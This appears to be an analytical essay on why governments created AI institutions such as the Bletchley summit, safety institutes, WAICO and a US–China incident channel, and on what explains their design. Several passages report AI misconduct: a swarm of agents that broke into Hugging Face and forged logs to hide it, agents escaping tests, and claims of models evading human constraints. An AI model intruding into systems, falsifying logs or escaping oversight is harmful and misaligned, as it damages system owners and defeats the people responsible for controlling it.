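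Some people think the warnings of 2023 were the decisive reason governments created AI summits and testing institutes. In their view, governments had associated AI with privacy and bias until leading scientists told them it might kill everyone. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical critique of the argument that AI systems will seek power, assumes this history is correct. It describes Bletchley simply as a summit on existential risk, and says governments' concern now needs a much stronger argument to support it.

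A more sceptical view is that the warnings gave states a respectable reason to pursue what they already wanted, such as prestige or a new subject to discuss with a rival. Others blame AI companies. The rights group AlgorithmWatch argues in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* that talk of future disaster diverts attention from the harm these companies cause now. Another possibility is that governments reacted mainly to events and would have done so even if nobody had written about extinction.

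More than one of these explanations can be true, since an accident is more alarming if someone has predicted it. But each would leave different evidence.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The arguments were decisive | Officials heard them before deciding, and then changed course | The institution is older, or its founders rejected the arguments |
| States wanted the institution anyway | Similar plans existed before the warnings | The government accepted costs in order to keep the focus on extreme risks |
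| Companies used the arguments to shape the rules | Companies asked for particular terms and got them | Governments refused what the companies asked for |
| Incidents mattered more | Officials name an incident as their reason | Officials had made their plans before the incident |

A warning that came before an institution did not necessarily cause it, although dates can rule out warnings that came later. Cause is especially hard to establish here because the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 prompted both the warnings and much of the political interest in AI. A summit held a few weeks after a warning might have happened anyway.

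### The older institutions

In 2019, the OECD adopted its principles and the Council of Europe began work on its treaty. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. The warnings of 2023 therefore cannot explain why any of these exist. Researchers had written about existential risk from AI long before 2023, but AlgorithmWatch says that US government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks.

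The treaty's negotiators finished in 2024, late enough to respond to the warnings, but they added no rules for frontier models and did not mention extinction.

In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen repeated the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction in a speech, and three months later legislators agreed to change the proposed AI Act to include extra duties for models with "systemic risk". This sequence is weak evidence that the extinction argument caused the change, since ChatGPT had already exposed a gap in the original proposal. The Act's preamble is better evidence, because it refers to international work that had identified "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves. The Bletchley Declaration describes the problem of control in nearly the same words, and the G7's Hiroshima code lists models that copy themselves. The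 2023 debate therefore influenced the Act's text, although it did not start the legislation. The chapter containing the extra duties also covers public health and fundamental rights, so legislators who dismissed the risk of extinction could still have supported it.

G7 leaders started the Hiroshima Process about ten days before the extinction statement appeared, so the statement cannot have prompted it. The earlier open letter calling for a pause could have prompted it, but so could ChatGPT.

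UN Secretary-General António Guterres backed an AI agency in June 2023, citing scientists and developers who had called AI an existential threat on a par with nuclear war. The warnings clearly influenced his proposal, but governments did not create the agency. They later founded a scientific panel and a dialogue, which many supported because they wanted a voice and help with development. China justified its new organisation mainly by unequal access to AI. The American officials behind the G20's Carolina Principles were partly reacting against existential-risk arguments, which they thought would lead to harmful regulation.

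### Who persuaded the British government?

The Bletchley summit is the strongest evidence that existential-risk arguments had influence. In March 2023, a British policy paper on AI treated existential risk as high-impact but low-probability and proposed relying on existing regulators. By early June, Sunak had announced a summit on AI safety. *Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) attributes the change in British policy to a sense of crisis after the release of generative AI models and to the portrayal of AI as a threat to humanity.

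On 24 May, two weeks before announcing the summit, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", according to the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). The statement also described Britain as "well placed to lead the international discussion" on safety measures. It does not record who first suggested a summit.

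Later accounts differ on where the idea for the summit came from. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, reports that the three executives argued that Britain could lead an international summit. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) says Sunak invited them to a summit Britain was already planning. If TIME is right, the executives did not give him the idea at that meeting, though they may have encouraged it.

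TIME's sources also remembered Sunak asking the executives why they had signed the extinction statement, but the Center for AI Safety did not publish it until 30 May. The executives may have signed before publication and told Sunak, or the sources may have confused two conversations. The official record is more reliable on the date, and it confirms that existential risk came up before the announcement.

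Sunak had other reasons to hold a summit. A House of Lords committee had proposed something similar in 2018, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* describes Britain as "seeking a global role". Sunak said he wanted to make the country the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation". Afterwards, the Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* (2023) judged that he would be happy with the event's fairly optimistic public story.

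Existential risk was more than a pretext for Rishi Sunak when he hosted the 2023 AI Safety Summit. The Institute for Government (2023), a British think tank, reported that a week before the summit, critics were complaining of a "doom-laden focus on hypothetical future risks" and some world leaders had not confirmed that they would come. Sunak could have chosen an easier subject. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported that he instead pressed other countries to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". The final declaration included the word "catastrophic".

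The Bletchley summit fell far short of what some campaigners wanted. Before the summit, *Taking control* (2023), a set of proposals for reducing extinction risk, said that an "adequate" result would require every participant to acknowledge that developing frontier AI posed a risk of extinction, and to agree in principle to limit further growth in the scale of models. It rated voluntary measures that did not address extinction as "insufficient". Bletchley was insufficient by this standard, so existential-risk arguments had more influence over the decision to meet than over the commitments governments made there.

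The British testing institute has a more mixed origin. The government announced the task force behind it in April 2023, before the extinction statement, and at first wanted it to build Britain's AI capability as well as work on safety. In June the government chose Ian Hogarth, an investor who had warned publicly about "God-like AI", to lead it, and its work focused more clearly on safety. Even then, existential risk was only part of the justification. In his October speech, Sunak cited intelligence warnings about weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation, and called a complete loss of control one of the "most unlikely but extreme cases", according to *Update on the UK AI Summit and the UK’s Plans*. Those security concerns alone could have justified a testing body.

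Without the existential-risk arguments, Britain might well have hosted some kind of AI summit in 2023, but probably not one devoted to frontier models. Another country probably would not have hosted one instead. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* notes that Britain did not compete with other countries to host the event, and that the alternative was no meeting at all. The advice Sunak received in May 2023 would be better evidence than these reconstructions of what would have happened. Henry de Zoete, his AI adviser, led the government's work on both the summit and the institute, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*.

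### What the companies gained

Critics of the summit pointed to the companies' access to the government. *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), a dossier by the campaign group The Citizens, describes Matt Clifford, an adviser who helped to prepare the summit, as on leave from Entrepreneur First, an investment company whose investors included two founders of DeepMind. Such connections show that the companies could easily get a hearing, but not what they asked for or whether they got it.

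The evidence about the testing arrangements is clearer. According to TIME, the executives promised early access to their models in May 2023, and British officials then asked for the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which would have let testers examine it much more closely. The companies refused. Officials dropped the request when they realised they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface. They also thought it more important to keep the companies cooperative than to press them. The companies agreed not to keep logs of the government's tests. They had a good security reason to withhold the weights, since anyone who stole a copy could run the model, but they still influenced how much the new institute could inspect.

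*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024. Most participants represented the technology industry, and they helped make some forms of regulation seem natural and others infeasible or even anti-American. This is good evidence that industry influenced a national debate, but the hearings did not create an international institution, and Congress has still not passed a general AI law.

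AlgorithmWatch thinks fear of extinction helps the AI industry, but David Sacks, one of Trump's AI advisers, thinks it hurts the industry. According to Fortune (Roytburg, 2025), he blamed a "doomer industrial complex", financed by wealthy supporters of effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with its money), for turning people against AI. Money from companies and philanthropists probably helped the arguments reach officials, but that does not show that the officials believed them or acted on them.

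The events of 2026 count against the strongest version of the claim that AI companies used talk of extinction to control policy. By September, several heads of AI companies were calling for the United States and China to coordinate on safety, and some in the industry wanted to slow development. But according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, the Trump administration had "flatly rejected" calls to slow down, and China's foreign ministry warned against "fear-mongering".

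AI companies had more success in avoiding binding rules. Chen (2026), in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported for Reuters that one idea for the September talks was to ask American and Chinese AI companies to "police themselves" and share information about cyberattacks. But this idea also suited a US administration that opposed new regulation, so the companies may not have been behind it.

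### The incidents of 2026

Officials have been more open about why they wanted a channel between Washington and Beijing. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. In May, Chen reported that White House officials thought such systems had made a "channel of communication" with China essential.

*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), also citing officials, similarly reports that alarm about Mythos in both capitals prompted quiet discussions before Trump's visit to Beijing that month. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said he had urged Trump's incoming team to continue the AI dialogue but found it uninterested. He added, "That's all changed in the past few weeks." Sullivan has an interest in portraying the talks as a return to his own policy, but Trump administration officials,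 who had no such interest, also cited Mythos.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became worried after the heads of large American banks told him how vulnerable their banks were. He then recommended internally that the government review future models before release. This had little to do with extinction, since the fear that criminals will empty bank accounts doesn't depend on a theory of superintelligence.

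The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* cites an April Wall Street Journal report that administration officials were tracking several dangers of AI, including systems that escape control and catastrophic misuse. Some officials were therefore still considering loss of control before the Beijing summit, though they mentioned hacking when they explained the talks.

Existential-risk arguments may also have had an indirect effect through Anthropic. Its founders started the company because they thought other developers did not take safety seriously enough, and the company itself warned the administration about Mythos. A company with different founders might have released the model without warning the administration. This is a plausible inference, but the officials' statements about Mythos are direct evidence.

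The attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, came too late to explain the US and Chinese decision to hold talks on AI. In July, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the platform's systems and forged logs to hide the intrusion. OpenAI and outside researchers publicly described the swarm in late August. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) had already relayed a report on 21 July that the talks were planned. Two days later, Trump said that he and Xi had discussed AI in Beijing in May, according to Asia Times (2026).

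The attack could still have influenced the agenda. The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports* argues that the planned talks had no clear subject until the agent incidents led to one. By September, preventing AI-directed cyberattacks was at the top of the American agenda. Bessent proposed the incident alerts on 20 September, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

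The timing is consistent with the Hugging Face attack having changed the agenda, but none of the officials quoted in these reports said that it had. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, had already suggested in May, before the attack, a hotline through which the two governments could report suspected AI incidents without blame. The attack probably made it easier to win support for such a proposal.

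The rise in AI-assisted hacking by people is an even weaker candidate. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Most of the rise came after Trump and Xi had agreed on the channel, so it did not create the channel, though it could give both governments a reason to keep it.

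Both governments also had ordinary diplomatic motives. Chen reported that Chinese officials saw the AI talks as a major achievement to announce at the September summit. In May, China had already suggested a formal dialogue led by finance officials. Beijing also hoped to reopen discussion of American export controls on chips, but the United States kept them out of the AI talks.

Sullivan thought Xi had supported a channel in principle as early as 2023, but with much less urgency than the Americans. According to four people who attended the Geneva talks in 2024, Chinese officials there dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical. The idea of talks predated Mythos, but Mythos is the best-documented reason the Trump administration took it up.

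### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics argue that focusing on extinction diverts attention from people AI is harming now, for example through discrimination or misinformation. If they are right, existential-risk arguments may have prevented some institutions as well as helped create others.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this claim in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis after seeing the results. They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms, or emphasised its benefits, then measured how much participants worried about different risks.

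The participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophic risks but no less worried about immediate harms. Hoes concluded in a University of Zurich statement (2025) that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

This is strong evidence against the idea that a person who hears about extinction simply stops worrying about bias. But the experiments let participants worry about both problems and did not measure what happens when people have to choose between them. A diplomat preparing a two-day summit has to leave subjects out, and a ministry that assigns its few AI specialists to frontier models has fewer left to work on discrimination. The experiments also did not measure how a person's attention changes over months of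 news coverage. They therefore do not establish the broader conclusion that *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, draws from them, which is that the distraction claim is untrue in general.

Officials may also work for years on a subject that few voters think about, because a minister or an ally considers it important. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, and that people respond more to AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, public demand is unlikely to explain the Bletchley summit. Scientists and executives who spoke to ministers directly are more likely to have prompted it.

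*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes individual concern from institutional attention. It says the experiments do not show how governments distribute money, expertise and regulatory effort. For the more serious version of the distraction claim, it cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues arguing that influential governance agendas can make existing harms less visible.

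The institutional record gives some support to the claim that existential-risk arguments drew attention away from other harms. The Bletchley summit's focus on frontier AI left little room to discuss the workers and communities that unions and rights groups wanted to talk about. But the arguments did not stop work on rights, since European governments completed both the AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty within seven months of the summit. The EU later postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems because businesses and governments were not ready. Neither that reason nor the lobbying for simpler rules depended on fear of extinction.

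The clearest case of an issue losing attention came in 2025, when Britain's institute set aside the subject of bias to concentrate on security and crime. By then the British government was talking more about national security than about extinction.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) explains why the wider claim is hard to prove. Critics say, for example, that warnings about extinction increase excitement about AI and investment in it. They would have to show that the warnings, rather than ChatGPT, caused the increase, and that the investment then drew attention away from present harms. For governments, a better test would compare one ministry's staff, spending and meeting agendas before and after 2023 with those of similar ministries that paid little attention to existential risk.

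### The warnings of autumn 2026

In late summer 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and other American laboratories called for "pacing the frontier", or managing how fast the most advanced AI develops. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, although he considered current models low-risk. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reported both cases and a surge in public attention.

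By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio urged people who put safety first to leave the leading companies.

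Someone who resigns over a warning gives up a job, which is good evidence of sincerity but does not make the prediction correct. Nobody can check Hubinger's estimate against past cases, because the event has never happened. The estimate does show that at least one senior researcher working on the problem at a leading company considers the danger substantial. Critics in 2023 often described such warnings as advertising, but that explanation is less plausible when people leave a company and criticise it.

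These warnings are very unlikely to have caused the US–China channel, which goes back to the discussions in May. They may have increased the pressure for the White House Accord, signed in late September, but so may several AI companies' reports of agents that escaped from tests. No public record shows how much each contributed.

Chinese officials sent mixed signals. Around the start of September, China's internet regulator warned publicly of "extreme AI loss of control risks". Two weeks later, the foreign ministry complained about fear-mongering.

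In November Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). Chen reported that in May the same journal had accused Western countries of a "systematic ecosystem blockade" against Chinese AI.

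A party journal this prominent probably would not print this warning if the leadership found it unacceptable, but an essay does not commit the government to a policy. The essay also appeared months after the signing of China's AI organisation and weeks after the agreement on the incident channel, so it cannot explain either. If the essay reflects a change in Beijing's policy, Chinese negotiators might next propose limits on AI that improves itself.

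## Does framing or power explain how the institutions are designed?

Warnings about extinction influenced what governments discussed at Bletchley Park, but they do not explain why 28 countries attended instead of five or all 193 UN members, or why the result was a declaration instead of a treaty.

One explanation is that the way a problem is framed determines an institution's members, forum and legal form. On this view, for example, a rights framing leads to a convention among states with similar courts, while a development framing leads to a body open to every state.

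The other explanation starts with power. A government wants a forum where it will probably get its way and rules that place little burden on it. It chooses a design that offers both, then describes AI in terms that make the design look natural. For example, the United States could have opposed binding duties on companies in the Council of Europe's treaty simply to avoid passing a new law.

A government's sincere beliefs about AI often suit its interests, so many institutions fit both explanations. But if framing determines an institution's design, a new description of AI should lead to new members or a new legal form. If power determines it, the design should follow the interests of the strongest states, and one government may describe AI differently in different forums.

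### Design as the solution to a problem

*The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) offers a third explanation. It argues that states deliberately design institutions to advance their shared interests, so the design depends on what makes cooperation difficult. The paper examines five design features: who may join, which issues the institution covers, how much a central body does, who controls decisions, and how easily the rules can change.

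The theory links membership to the problem states are trying to solve. If each state could gain by breaking an agreement, a small group is easier to hold together, especially if it can limit the benefits to members who comply. If governments are unsure what others want, they can require applicants to do something that a country planning to ignore the rules would be less willing to do. The World Trade Organization, for example, makes applicants change their economic laws. Disagreement over who gains favors larger groups. Two rivals may each refuse a deal that helps the other more, but this matters less in a large group, where members also have more to offer one another.

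The table applies some of the theory's predictions to AI.

| What makes cooperation difficult | Design the theory predicts | AI institutions so far |
|---|---|---|
| States gain by cheating | Few members and a stronger central body | No agreed limit on frontier models to enforce |
| States are unsure what others want | Few members, with a price of admission | The Global Partnership on AI required support for the OECD Principles |
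| States disagree over who gains | Many members and several linked issues | The UN's bodies and WAICO are open to every state |
| Nobody knows the facts | A central body that gathers information | The International AI Safety Report and the UN's scientific panel |
| States cannot see what others are doing | A central body that monitors them | No international inspectorate |

The theory explains the scientific reports well but explains the lack of international inspection poorly. Governments have good reason to doubt what is happening in foreign laboratories, but the United States and China have not let an international body inspect theirs. Koremenos and colleagues expect states to be wary of giving up authority, which fits this refusal, but the theory did not predict it. The theory can also make conflicting predictions. A limit on frontier models would tempt states to cheat, which favours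 a small group, and would raise a dispute over who gains, which favours a large one. Koremenos and colleagues call their predictions conjectures, each of which holds only if everything else stays equal.

They also reject the idea that institutions merely reflect power. States fight over design because it affects results, and a design can outlast the balance of power that produced it. Japan and Germany still have no permanent seats on the UN Security Council because they could not reverse a decision from 1944–45.

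Framing has a small place in the theory. States negotiating the law of the sea dealt with some issues together that had little in common. Koremenos and colleagues attribute this to negotiators framing the issues as parts of the "common heritage of mankind". This concession is important for AI because governments disagree about what the problem is. The theory can help to explain how states would organise themselves to test models or share computing power, but not why they chose one of these tasks over the other.

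Roger (2016) makes a power-based objection in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*. He accepts that states try to design institutions for real challenges, but finds this a "weak and incomplete" explanation of why they increasingly choose informal bodies. His criticism matters for AI governance because most AI institutions, including the summits and the G20, are informal.

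### Fifteen institutions on one scale

The best attempt to measure the link between framing and design is the 2026 study by Guey and colleagues, who scored fifteen AI institutions and texts. They judged from public documents how strongly each one emphasises certain principles, giving each principle 0, 0.5 or 1. They then combined five of these scores into an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

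A negative score means an institution leans towards rights and safety, and a positive score means it leans towards sovereignty and development. The EU AI Act has the lowest possible score, −2, with full marks for rights and safety and none for the other three. WAICO scores +2.

Two other scales describe the institutions' design. Breadth of membership runs from 0 for a narrow club to 1 for a universal body. The network of AI safety institutes scores 0.25, the Bletchley summit 0.60 and the UN's panel and Dialogue 1. Formalisation runs from 0 to 5, and an institution earns one point each for a published founding document, permanent staff, its own budget, decision-making rules and a clear rule on who belongs.

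Framing and design appear to be related. The four most formalised cases are the EU AI Act (−2.0), the Council of Europe's treaty (−1.5), the OECD Principles (−1.0) and the Global Partnership on AI (−1.0). Their orientation scores average about −1.4. The three least formalised are WAICO (+2.0), the BRICS statement (+2.0) and China's 2023 Initiative (+1.5), which average about +1.8. Membership rules show a similar pattern. All five cases that screen members by values or capability have negative scores, while the four open to every state score between 0 and +2.

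This pattern fits the framing view, but it also fits the others. Rich democracies wrote most of the texts on the negative side, and they may have emphasised rights because their own laws already protected them. The OECD, the Council of Europe and the EU also had charters, staff and budgets long before they took up AI, so their high formalisation scores may reflect their age more than how they describe AI. A shared history could matter too. *The basic set up* (Hooghe, Lenz and Marks, 2019) describes a tension in every international organisation between scale and community. States may need many partners to solve a problem, but find it easier to accept detailed rules among partners they already trust.

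The index itself has two weaknesses. First, it puts rights and safety on the same side, so an institution that focuses only on discrimination can get the same score as one that focuses only on catastrophe. The OECD Principles, the Global Partnership, the Bletchley summit and the network of safety institutes all score −1.0, although they are very different. The index cannot show whether a rights framing and a safety framing lead to different designs, even though in practice the rights framing produced a treaty and the safety framing produced summits and testing agencies. Second, the index has three principles on one side and two on the other, so an institution that fully emphasised all five would score +1 and appear to favour sovereignty and development.

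Guey and colleagues scored only fifteen cases, choosing prominent ones to represent four blocs from more than a hundred that other researchers have listed. Choosing cases this way can make a pattern look stronger than it is. The scores also depend on judgement. For example, UNESCO has long had a charter, a secretariat and a budget, but its recommendation scores 3 for formalisation, while the OECD's principles score 4. Guey and colleagues acknowledge that other readers might score some cases differently, and they had not yet tested whether a second coder would reach the same results.

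The biggest problem is that WAICO was coded in June 2026, before its agreement was signed in July. Based on what China had said about it, WAICO scored 1 out of 5 for formalisation. The agreement supplies most of what was missing, so WAICO would now earn 4 or 5 points, as many as the Council of Europe's treaty or more. That change alone weakens the correlation between orientation and formalisation across the fifteen cases from about −0.8 to between −0.4 and −0.6, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 would be none. The average orientation of the cases that score 4 or more moves from −1.4 to −0.7.

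WAICO's orientation score might also fall. As Magliveras describes the agreement, one of its four purposes is to jointly address AI risks and promote "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy" AI. A coder who gave that purpose full weight could score WAICO closer to the middle.

Guey and colleagues were more accurate in three predictions they made before the signing. They expected WAICO to attract mainly developing countries absent from Western-led bodies, set no political condition for joining, and share few members with the Global Partnership. By early August it had 37 members, which SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists as sixteen in Asia (counting Russia), thirteen in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The agreement states no criteria for membership. Only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia had also joined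 the Global Partnership before it merged with the OECD's AI work. These results support the study's description of WAICO's position among AI institutions. They do not show why China chose that position, since a government would have made membership equally open whether it wanted followers or believed in equal access.

### The summits changed their subject but kept their form

The AI summits are a better test because their framing changed, from catastrophic risk in 2023 to economic growth, skills and access by 2026. Their legal form stayed the same, although it should have changed if framing determined it. Each host still invited governments to a meeting that ended in a voluntary declaration. Guey and colleagues scored only the first two summits, but their scores show the start of the shift in framing. Between Bletchley and Seoul, the orientation score moved from −1.0 to −0.5 and the emphasis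 on development rose from 0 to 1 on a scale with a maximum of 2, while formalisation stayed at 2.

This counts against the claim that framing determines how strongly states bind themselves. It is weaker evidence that power explains the design, because a non-binding declaration suits almost any subject and almost any government. Habit may also explain it, since copying the previous summit is easier for a host than negotiating a charter.

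The number of countries endorsing the main text more than tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, as the hosts gave more attention to matters that concern countries without frontier developers. This fits both the framing view and rational-design theory, under which a larger and more varied group will add issues so that each member gets something it wants. The wording also followed the interests of the strongest member. The United States refused to endorse the Paris text, then endorsed the New Delhi one, which was closer to its own policy.

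### One fear produced two designs

The Bletchley summit and the US–China incident channel both came partly from the fear that people could misuse or lose control of frontier AI. Bletchley produced a public declaration by 28 countries and the EU, while the channel includes only two governments. The "AI safety" framing is therefore too broad to determine who should take part.

A defender of the framing view could describe the problems more narrowly. At Bletchley, governments wanted to know how dangerous the models were, while in 2026 Washington and Beijing wanted to avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. This distinction is fair, but it makes the framing view harder to test. If every institution has its own framing, the view can't predict any design because it could fit all of them.

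Rational-design theory explains this case best. Research into an unknown danger benefits from many contributors, and every country has a stake in the results. A warning about a runaway agent has to reach the government that might retaliate, and the two governments don't need a central office if they can call each other directly.

The theory does not explain why the United States and China agreed to warn only each other about a runaway agent, but power does. Other countries would want the warning too, and the two governments could have offered it without weakening their own channel. They had little reason to accept the extra duty, and the countries left out could not force them to.

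### China in two forums at once

Forty-eight days after signing the agreement on WAICO, China joined the consensus on the G20's Carolina Principles, although the two texts describe AI differently. China had presented AI in Shanghai mainly as a source of inequality between countries that a new organisation should correct. The text it accepted in Chapel Hill treats new technologies mainly as industries that governments should avoid burdening with unnecessary rules. If framing had determined China's choices, the government would have found it hard to support both texts.

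Neither text required China to give up much, and both support national sovereignty. Gökkoyun (2026), in *ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı*, reported for the Turkish news agency Anadolu that Michael Kratsios told the ministers that adopting the principles did not mean harmonising their laws or standardising their regulators. Nine days after the ministers adopted the text, 北京日报, the Beijing city newspaper, published an opinion article with a headline accusing the United States of hiding selfish calculations in the principles. The article is not government policy, but it suggests that people in China could still criticise the text after China had endorsed it.

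In *美國白宮科技政策辦公室（OSTP）與商務部主導提出的《新興技術卡羅萊納原則》*, the Taiwanese commentator 陳 (2026) gives two reasons for China's decision. The first is that a clause against new AI regulators suited China, which regulates AI through existing agencies. The adopted text contains no such clause, although its preference for existing rules has a similar appeal. The second is that China avoided isolation and left the EU looking more isolated. This reason is more convincing because it does not depend on the wording.

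The case favours the power view, but mainly for commitments that are easy to make. Koremenos and colleagues point out that membership reveals little about a state if joining is too easy. China's endorsement in Chapel Hill and a small country's signature in Shanghai are uninformative for this reason. China's founding of WAICO reveals more, because China is providing the headquarters, has already ratified the agreement and will have to answer for the organisation if it fails.

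The negotiations in Chapel Hill also show the limits of American power. The United States chaired the G20, and the day before ministers adopted their text, it pressed members to avoid new rules for AI, according to Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026). The adopted text still allows new rules where existing ones fall short. As chair, the United States could choose the subject, but it needed the other members' consent to the wording.

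### Why China took no veto

WAICO's voting rules are the hardest part of its design to explain by power alone. Rational-design theory predicts that members who contribute more will get more control, as in the International Monetary Fund, where the largest economies have the most votes. China will probably be WAICO's most important contributor, yet it has neither a veto nor extra votes, which a founder that cared only about control would have asked for. The Council will also take "equitable geographical distribution" into account when it elects its chair, according to Magliveras.

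China's own framing may explain why it did not demand a veto. Since 2023 its government has told developing countries that every state deserves an equal voice and that a few powers should not control AI. Demanding a veto in an organisation that China founded on that promise would have been hard to justify, and some governments might have refused to sign. Even if China first chose this language because it was useful, the language then limited the designs China could propose.

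China may also have concluded that it did not need a veto. A majority could vote for a programme that China disliked but would struggle to carry it out without Chinese money or engineers. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, asks whether the open structure will lead to real pluralism or to members adopting Chinese-led standards in practice, and the voting rules allow either outcome.

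## Which must come first: national law, agreement or crisis?

People who want binding international rules on AI disagree about what has to happen first. Some think countries must start by passing their own laws, because a government can only promise what it can enforce at home. Others think the leading countries must first reach an agreement, because none of them will restrain its own companies while rivals press ahead. A third group expects little from either approach until a disaster changes what is politically possible.

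### National law first

EU leaders are the best-known advocates of legislating at home first. They passed the AI Act and then joined the Council of Europe's treaty, which they will implement through the Act.

A treaty applies to companies only through national law, so it has little effect until each government has a regulator that can enforce it. A domestic law can also give companies a reason to support a treaty that puts the same burden on their foreign competitors.

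This happened with the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays in 1978, and Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps. In later international talks, these countries wanted a worldwide ban on CFC sprays. The European Community had instead limited its capacity to produce CFCs, and it wanted a similar limit worldwide. Each side proposed a rule it already followed, and the Vienna Convention of 1985 included neither.

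American producers had resisted further limits, but in 1986 they backed an international one, partly because they expected stricter American rules and did not want foreign competitors to escape them. A year later, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs. The national bans contributed to this agreement, as did British scientists' report in 1985 of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Makers of spray cans also had cheap substitutes for CFCs, whereas no cheap substitute exists for a frontier model.

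The European treaty on AI gives this view some support. Only the EU has ratified it so far, and the EU already had a law to carry it out. Switzerland is still working out the legal changes it needs. The United States, by contrast, has no regulatory standard of its own to export, as Leicht points out. American companies therefore have no domestic burden they would want foreign competitors to share.

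But international texts have also come before national laws. The OECD agreed on its principles two years before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which later borrowed the OECD's definition of an AI system. The United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents without passing any law, because officials can keep that promise themselves. National law has to come first only when a government makes a specific promise about how its companies will behave. National law also does not always lead to a treaty. China has had binding rules on chatbots since 2023 and has not asked other countries to copy them.

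### Agreement first

This view rests on the fear of losing to a less careful rival. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) point out in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that a national law can stop companies in one country from neglecting safety to get ahead of each other, but that countries competing in the same way each have a reason to weaken their rules.

How strong an agreement has to be depends on what each government would do if it trusted the other. If the United States and China would each hold back as long as the other did, they are in what game theorists call a stag hunt, and they mainly need reassurance, such as shared test results. If each would rather race ahead while the other held back, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement needs inspections and penalties.

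The Washington Naval Treaty is a precedent for agreement coming first. After the First World War, Britain, the United States and Japan were building expensive battleships, and none wanted to stop unless the others did. In February 1922 they signed a treaty with France and Italy to scrap ships, build almost no new battleships for ten years, and keep the American, British and Japanese battleship fleets in the ratio 5:5:3.

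Leicht notes that the powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty only once Britain could no longer afford the naval race and the United States had little need for more ships. The treaty set no limit on the number of cruisers, so the navies competed in those instead, and in 1934 Japan announced that it would withdraw. Countries could see whether the others were complying because a battleship under construction is hard to hide. Compliance with an AI agreement would be harder to check, because a company can train a model in a data centre that looks like any other.

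The fear of losing to rivals has affected AI policy. According to Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, French and German misgivings led to weaker rules on foundation models in the AI Act. Britain's government promised to regulate AI but has concentrated on attracting American investment. Even so, the EU and China both adopted binding rules without waiting for the United States. Governments will accept some limits on their own, though probably fewer if those limits might slow their best developers.

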